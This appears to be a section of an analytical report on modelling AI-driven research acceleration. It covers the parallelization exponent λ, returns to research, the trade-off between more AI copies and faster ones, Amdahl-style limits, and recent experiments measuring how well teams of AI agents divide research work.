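Under GATE's conversion, an exponent of 0.7 for research work would become about 0.25 for dollars. The remaining disagreement is between 0.7 and 0.4, and even this comparison is rough, because Epoch AI describes the Stockfish figure as an exponent for human labour although it comes from a count of tests.

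### What λ changes once r is known

Suppose a modeller has settled on a value of r and must still choose λ. After full automation on fixed hardware, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λ−β), where S is software efficiency. Since β equals λ/r, the exponent can also be written as

**λ − β = λ(1 − 1/r)**

The sign of the expression depends only on r. λ scales the whole expression, so a higher λ makes an explosion faster and a slowdown steeper. The effect is modest when r is close to 1. At r = 1.25, a thousandfold improvement in software multiplies the growth rate by about 1.7 if λ is 0.4 and by 2.6 if λ is 0.7.

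The first jump is much more sensitive. If automation multiplies the number of effective researchers by a thousand, the jump is about eight times as large at λ = 0.7 as at λ = 0.4. To see how the two effects combine, take Forethought's estimate that AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months. A thousandfold improvement would take about five years at that pace. After the jump, the law of motion gives these times instead:

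| Returns to research | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8, so progress slows after the jump | 5.4 months | 4 weeks |
| r = 1.25, so progress accelerates after the jump | 2.9 months | 9 days |

Over this range, λ matters more than r. A field with λ at 0.7 whose progress is slowing improves a thousandfold in a third of the time that an accelerating field with λ at 0.4 needs. The accelerating field overtakes it only after nearly five months, when software in both has improved more than two-millionfold. Software may reach its limit before then. GATE's default limit is a ten-thousandfold improvement, while Davidson and Houlden assume at least a millionfold is possible.

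Progress can be fast even if r is below 1, and little may happen within a year even if r is above 1, provided λ is low enough. Anyone preparing for a takeoff therefore needs estimates of both, and the evidence for λ is weaker.

### Errors to check for

The easiest error is to mix units, which can affect r as well as λ. Both must refer to the same input when a modeller uses them to calculate β. GATE's hardware parameters show how hard this is to check. Epoch AI divides the labour exponent, 0.4, by a return of 5.2 from Davidson's work to get a φ of 0.077. But Forethought describes Davidson's hardware estimates as returns to cumulative research *spending*. If that means the same dollars as in GATE, the right calculation is 0.14/5.2, or 0.027. With a φ of 0.077, a steady 10 per cent annual rise in spending improves hardware efficiency by about 18 per cent a year, while a return of 5.2 implies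 about 52 per cent. If Davidson first divided spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues do, his figure is closer to a return to labour and GATE's calculation may be fine.

Another error is to apply the stepping-on-toes penalty twice. In a model like Davidson's, which adds up I^λ over time, the level of technology depends on that total raised to the power 1/β. If r is 1.25 and λ is 0.7, the correct power is 1.25/0.7, or about 1.8. A modeller who uses 1.25 applies the penalty once in r and again in the total. The model then behaves as if r were 0.88, so growth slows when it should explode.

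Double counting can be harder to notice when one cause enters a model in two places. Long training runs, for example, are one reason to choose a low λ. But Davidson and Houlden already allow for training time in their estimate of the first jump, and in one variant they also make developers spend part of each software improvement on faster training. Lowering λ because of long training runs would count that delay again. The variant barely changed their results, and the probability of fitting three years of progress into one moved by at most one percentage point.

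The easiest mistake to make is to vary λ while holding β fixed, because this also changes r. Suppose λ is 0.4 and β is 0.32, so that r is 1.25. Raising only λ to 0.7 increases r to 2.2, and a thousandfold improvement in software then multiplies the growth rate by 14, compared with 2.6 if β also rose to keep r at 1.25. Lowering only λ to 0.2 reduces r to 0.63 and removes the explosion. Varying λ this way mostly tests the effect of r, and it ignores the historical evidence that r was about 1.25. Davidson and Houlden avoid this by drawing p (their symbol for λ) and r independently and letting β adjust. They acknowledge the objection that β is more fundamental, but answer that the best available evidence is about r.

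Their answer works for uncertainty about past research, but it doesn't cover a modeller who accepts a λ of 0.4 for human researchers and expects AI copies to divide the work better. Ideas in the field are still as hard to find, so β should stay at 0.32 when λ goes up. The resulting rise in r to 2.2 is a real prediction that needs its own evidence.

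## Comparing many copies with fewer, faster ones

A laboratory with a fixed amount of computing power can run many AI researchers at ordinary speed or fewer at higher speed. The exponent λ applies to the number of researchers but not to their serial speed, so the two options can give very different rates of progress even if the total amount of thinking is the same.

### The exchange rate

If every part of the research process, including the experiments, runs s times as fast, progress is also s times as fast. Running s times as many copies speeds up progress by only s^λ. Speed helps more whenever λ is below 1, because a researcher who works ten times as fast can do ten people's work in sequence and use each result in the next step, which ten people working at once can't do. Matching a tenfold increase in speed takes 10^(1/λ) times as many copies, which is about 27 times as many at λ = 0.7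 and 316 times as many at λ = 0.4.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses this conversion to express the growth of AI companies as a speedup. He estimates that their research workforce, adjusted for quality, has been doubling every year. With Davidson's exponent of 0.7, each doubling is equivalent to the same employees working 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times as fast.

Speed usually costs extra computing power. If a copy that runs s times as fast needs s^c times as much computing, a fixed stock of chips can run only s^(−c) times as many copies, and the pace changes by a factor of

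**s × (s^(−c))^λ = s^(1 − cλ)**

Running fewer, faster copies yields more progress when c is below 1/λ, which is about 1.4 at λ = 0.7 and 2.5 at λ = 0.4. The table applies this to a laboratory whose chips could run 1,000 times as many copies at ordinary speed as it formerly had researchers.

| Use of the chips | Pace at λ = 0.4 | Pace at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times the staff at ordinary speed | 16 | 126 |
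| 100 times the staff at 10 times the speed (c = 1) | 63 | 251 |
| 10 times the staff at 10 times the speed (c = 2) | 25 | 50 |

If c is 2, the laboratory should choose speed at λ = 0.4 and copies at λ = 0.7.

This simple calculation has two weak points. The cost exponent c can't stay constant, because no amount of money makes today's chips run a model arbitrarily fast. Faster thinking also doesn't speed up experiments. Greenblatt guesses that researchers with a tenth of the computing power for experiments would work about 2.5 times more slowly, which gives computing a weight of 0.4 and labour a weight of 0.6. With these weights, thinking ten times as fast raises the pace by a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4, while ten times as many copies raise it by a factor of about 2.6. Speed is still the better choice, but the gain is much smaller than the factor of 10 in the simple calculation. Even a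 factor of 4 may be too high if researchers spend most of their time waiting for long training runs.

### Speed-ups in models built for headcounts

Davidson's 2023 model applies the exponent of 0.7 to all research input, whatever caused it to rise. Some readers objected that this penalises speed-ups that involve no extra parallel work. Suppose coding takes up half of researchers' time and AI takes it over. The same people then finish projects twice as fast without any new researchers working alongside them, but the model counts this as a speed-up of only 1.6 times.

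Davidson also replies to critics who want a much lower exponent. With the model's default settings, lowering it from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation from 2040 to 2045. Davidson accepts that the penalty may be harsher than he assumed, but points out that a harsher penalty increases the benefit of running fewer, faster copies once AI can do the research. In the table above, switching to tenfold speed at c = 1 quadruples the pace at λ = 0.4 but only doubles it at λ = 0.7. The switch makes up for part of the loss from a low λ, but the laboratory with λ = 0.7 is still four times as fast.

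The "slow corporations" thought experiment, which raises the same issue, compares an ordinary AI company with an automated one that has 50 times as many researchers, who are also more capable and work 50 times as fast. One objection is that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that managing them would be very hard. But even at λ = 0.4, a harsh penalty, the extra workers are equivalent to a speed-up of about 4.8 times (50^0.4). If they contributed nothing, the company would still have researchers who work 50 times as fast. How much it gained from that speed would depend mainly on its experiments.

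### Smarter researchers and more researchers

AI systems will also become more capable, and takeoff models often convert this improvement into an equivalent number of extra copies. Chan and colleagues, like Tadepalli, doubt that any number of weak researchers could replace one excellent one. If they are right, this conversion understates the value of greater capability. A few months into an intelligence explosion, the best systems might make advances that no number of human-level researchers could make in the same time.

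Davidson agrees that smarter systems will probably drive most of the progress. He accounts for this by measuring the effects of small differences in ability and extrapolating to larger ones. For example, if raising researchers' productivity by one standard deviation is as useful as tripling their number, and either change makes progress 1.5 times as fast, he assumes that each further standard deviation multiplies the pace by 1.5 again. A workforce smart enough to make progress ten times as fast then counts as about 500 times as many ordinary researchers, even if no number of them could really match it.

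Davidson admits that adding literal copies could not keep helping at a constant rate forever. But most of the "copies" in his model stand for better researchers, and he thinks the benefits of quality may well continue. He hopes that his two unrealistic assumptions, constant returns to copies and treating better researchers as extra copies, roughly cancel out. This defence does not cover a model that applies the same constant exponent to a count of actual copies, because that model makes only the first assumption.

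The conversion is also uncertain. Davidson's median settings imply that ten times as much effective training computing makes researchers four times as productive. When he recalculated the figure from a survey of laboratory staff and an estimate of the computing needed to produce a better expert, he got 2.2. The figure could be higher for systems beyond the human range, since the first system to surpass every person might find many ideas that are easy for it but were out of reach for everyone before. Davidson suggests looking for signs of this among the best human researchers, for example by comparing the tenth best with the best.

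### Why λ may fall as teams grow

A constant λ implies that each doubling of the workforce speeds up research by the same percentage, however large the workforce already is. Computer scientists use a different rule, Amdahl's law, for programs that run on many processors. If a share σ of the work has to happen in sequence, n processors speed up the program by

**1 ÷ (σ + (1 − σ)/n)**

The speed-up can never exceed 1/σ, so 5 per cent serial work limits it to 20 times. *Scalability* (Kale, 2019) gives the example of a program that is 99 per cent parallel and runs only about 50 times as fast on 100 machines. The table compares the two rules for research. Its last column gives the value of λ that someone would measure by slightly enlarging a team of that size if Amdahl's law were true.

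| Researchers, relative to before | Pace with constant λ = 0.7 | Pace with 5 per cent serial work | λ measured at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 | 6.9 | 0.66 |
| 100 times | 25 | 17 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 times | 126 | 19.6 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 times | 16,000 | 20 | almost 0 |

The two rules give similar results for a small team, and Amdahl's law predicts larger gains at first. With a millionfold increase in researchers, their predictions differ by a factor of about 800. The trade-off between copies and speed also changes under Amdahl's law. With a hundred times as many researchers, λ falls to 0.16, and faster copies are the better choice unless c is above about 6.

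Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job with a fixed serial share, which is too rigid for research. A larger team can take on different problems, and better tools can turn serial work into parallel work.

### Trammell's ceiling

Trammell allows for such tools by treating parallelization technology as a separate input. The effective input is the smaller of I, the research input, and P, the amount that current tools can put to use. In his robot factory example, an accurate simulator of the production line would raise P by letting engineers test many changes at once.

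Once AI has automated the research, I can grow very quickly, and Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input, the usual models are right.
- If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but doesn't make it keep rising.

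A simple version of this ceiling can be added to the law of motion by assuming that I is proportional to the level of software, A, and that P is proportional to A^q. If q is below 1, the ceiling eventually limits research and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(qλ − β). Progress then accelerates only if q is greater than β/λ, which equals 1/r. At r = 1.25, q must exceed 0.8, so each doubling of A has to increase the number of researchers that the laboratory can use by more than 74 per cent. At r = 2, an increase of more than 41 per cent is enough. A software intelligence explosion therefore still requires an r above 1, but that condition no longer guarantees one.

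A laboratory could not avoid the ceiling by running every possible experiment at once. Trammell notes that even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters had only two possible values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store. Raising the ceiling is itself a research problem, so the same limits apply.

Easier coordination should raise the ceiling at first, and Trammell also lists advantages of AI that don't depend on coordination. Each system can develop better judgement about which research to pursue, and AI researchers presumably won't leave to found competing companies the way human researchers do.

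One possible reply is that agents with better memory that exchange their internal states directly instead of through text could remove most of the coordination problem, though experiments would still take time. Another is that the argument concerns technological progress, so it doesn't rule out explosive economic growth from robots that build more robots. Chan and colleagues share Trammell's doubts about the standard equations. They point out that the evidence for these equations comes from growth rates of a few per cent a year, far below those of an intelligence explosion.

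### Measuring λ with teams of agents

Trammell proposes testing how well AI research can be divided among agents by giving larger and larger groups of them the same problem for a fixed period. His example is the NanoGPT speedrun, which *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes as training a tiny language model to a set level of accuracy on eight GPUs as fast as possible. He also suggests studying the history of the speedrun's records. Researchers could have found the improvements all at once if they work independently of one another, but probably had to find them in order if they work only in combination.

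The experiment has to separate the effect of λ from the growing difficulty of further progress. One way is to measure how long teams of different sizes take to reach the same result, since they all face the same difficulties. If a team with k times as many agents takes 1/m as long, λ is log m ÷ log k.

Existing work on the speedrun doesn't provide this measurement. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce 19 of the speedrun's records with various hints, but it compares models and search methods, not team sizes. The test in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* is closer to Trammell's proposal. On the related task of improving the training of a small language model, four agents working in parallel did no better than one. On a programming contest problem, four agents beat one by 21 per cent. The first result doesn't establish that λ is near zero,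 because final scores can't show whether the four agents reached the same level sooner.

Software engineering provides better evidence on time. In *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), agents had six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch, without internet access. They chose their own tasks and shared code, messages and findings. On pandoc, a document converter, 128 agents passed 30 per cent of the tests by the 30-minute checkpoint, 32 agents by the 60-minute checkpoint and 8 agents by the 90-minute checkpoint. If these were the exact times, 16 times as many agents would have been three times as fast, which gives a λ of about 0.4. But the checkpoints were half an hour apart, so the true speed-up could have been anywhere from two times (a λ of 0.25) to well above three. The result also comes from only one program, and rebuilding a known program is easier to divide than research.

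Final scores on pandoc kept rising with team size, from 34 per cent for one agent to 51 per cent for 128 and 55 per cent for 1,024. On other tasks, extra agents stop helping at much smaller team sizes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave agents 12 hours to improve solutions to problems such as writing fast GPU code and formalising a proof. On all four tasks where they tried very large teams, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64. The best result from ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent. Sharing results helped small teams but led large ones to converge on one solution.

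The tools agents used to share findings could explain part of the difference between the two studies. Zhan and colleagues' agents could search the full history of shared findings, while the largest teams in Wang and colleagues' study had a forum whose index listed only new and unread posts. The tasks also differ, since a large program has many more parts to build than a piece of GPU code.

A constant λ is an especially poor description when agents work alone and only the best attempt counts. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Wang and colleagues give the expected best of N attempts as roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N), which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of N. Going from 100 agents to a million raises the expected best score from about 3.0 to 5.3 standard deviations above the mean.

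### When copies beat speed

Some of these experiments also compare copies with serial work, and the copies often do better. On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, an agent averaged 52.0 points after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. Two cooperating agents, working 6 hours each, scored 5.4 points more than one. If the scoring software also ran twice as fast, an agent twice as fast would do 12 hours' work in 6, so doubling speed would have helped much less than doubling the number of agents. In *AIRA_2*, eight agents working for 3 hours on data science competitions ranked slightly higher on average than one agent working for 24 hours (the 60th percentile against the 57th). That gap is within the margin of error, but it grew to 7.5 points when both had six times as long. Sharing mattered here too, as eight agents that didn't build on one another's solutions did hardly better after 72 hours than one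 agent in the same time.

These results seem to contradict the exchange rate, under which speed is worth at least as much as copies when both use the same resources. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei et al., 2026) examines this conflict. It gave language models 48 queries to find the best solution to a search problem, either in one long attempt or divided among two to four independent attempts. The paper proves that dividing the queries can't beat the best possible single attempt, because one searcher could make all the same queries in sequence. The models usually did better with divided queries anyway. On a search through a tree with misleading branches, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.94 with four attempts. On a logic problem, it fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76.

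The models did badly in long attempts because they settled on a poor solution early and kept refining it. A search rule of a few lines scored 0.96 on the tree without splitting the search into separate attempts. Regular summaries of what it had already tried also helped the one model that JafariRaviz and colleagues tested with them. The advantage of copies here comes from a weakness in how the models search. A fast agent could avoid it by starting afresh several times and keeping its best result, so developers could get the benefit of separate attempts without giving up speed. The experiment used small puzzles and, for GPT-5, minimal reasoning, so newer models may waste less of a long attempt.

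*Avalon-M1* describes the largest reported team, a group of about 10,000 agents working at once that produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's researchers chose which version of the problem each group worked on and carried insights from one group to another. They never tried a single agent, so nobody knows how much the additional agents contributed.
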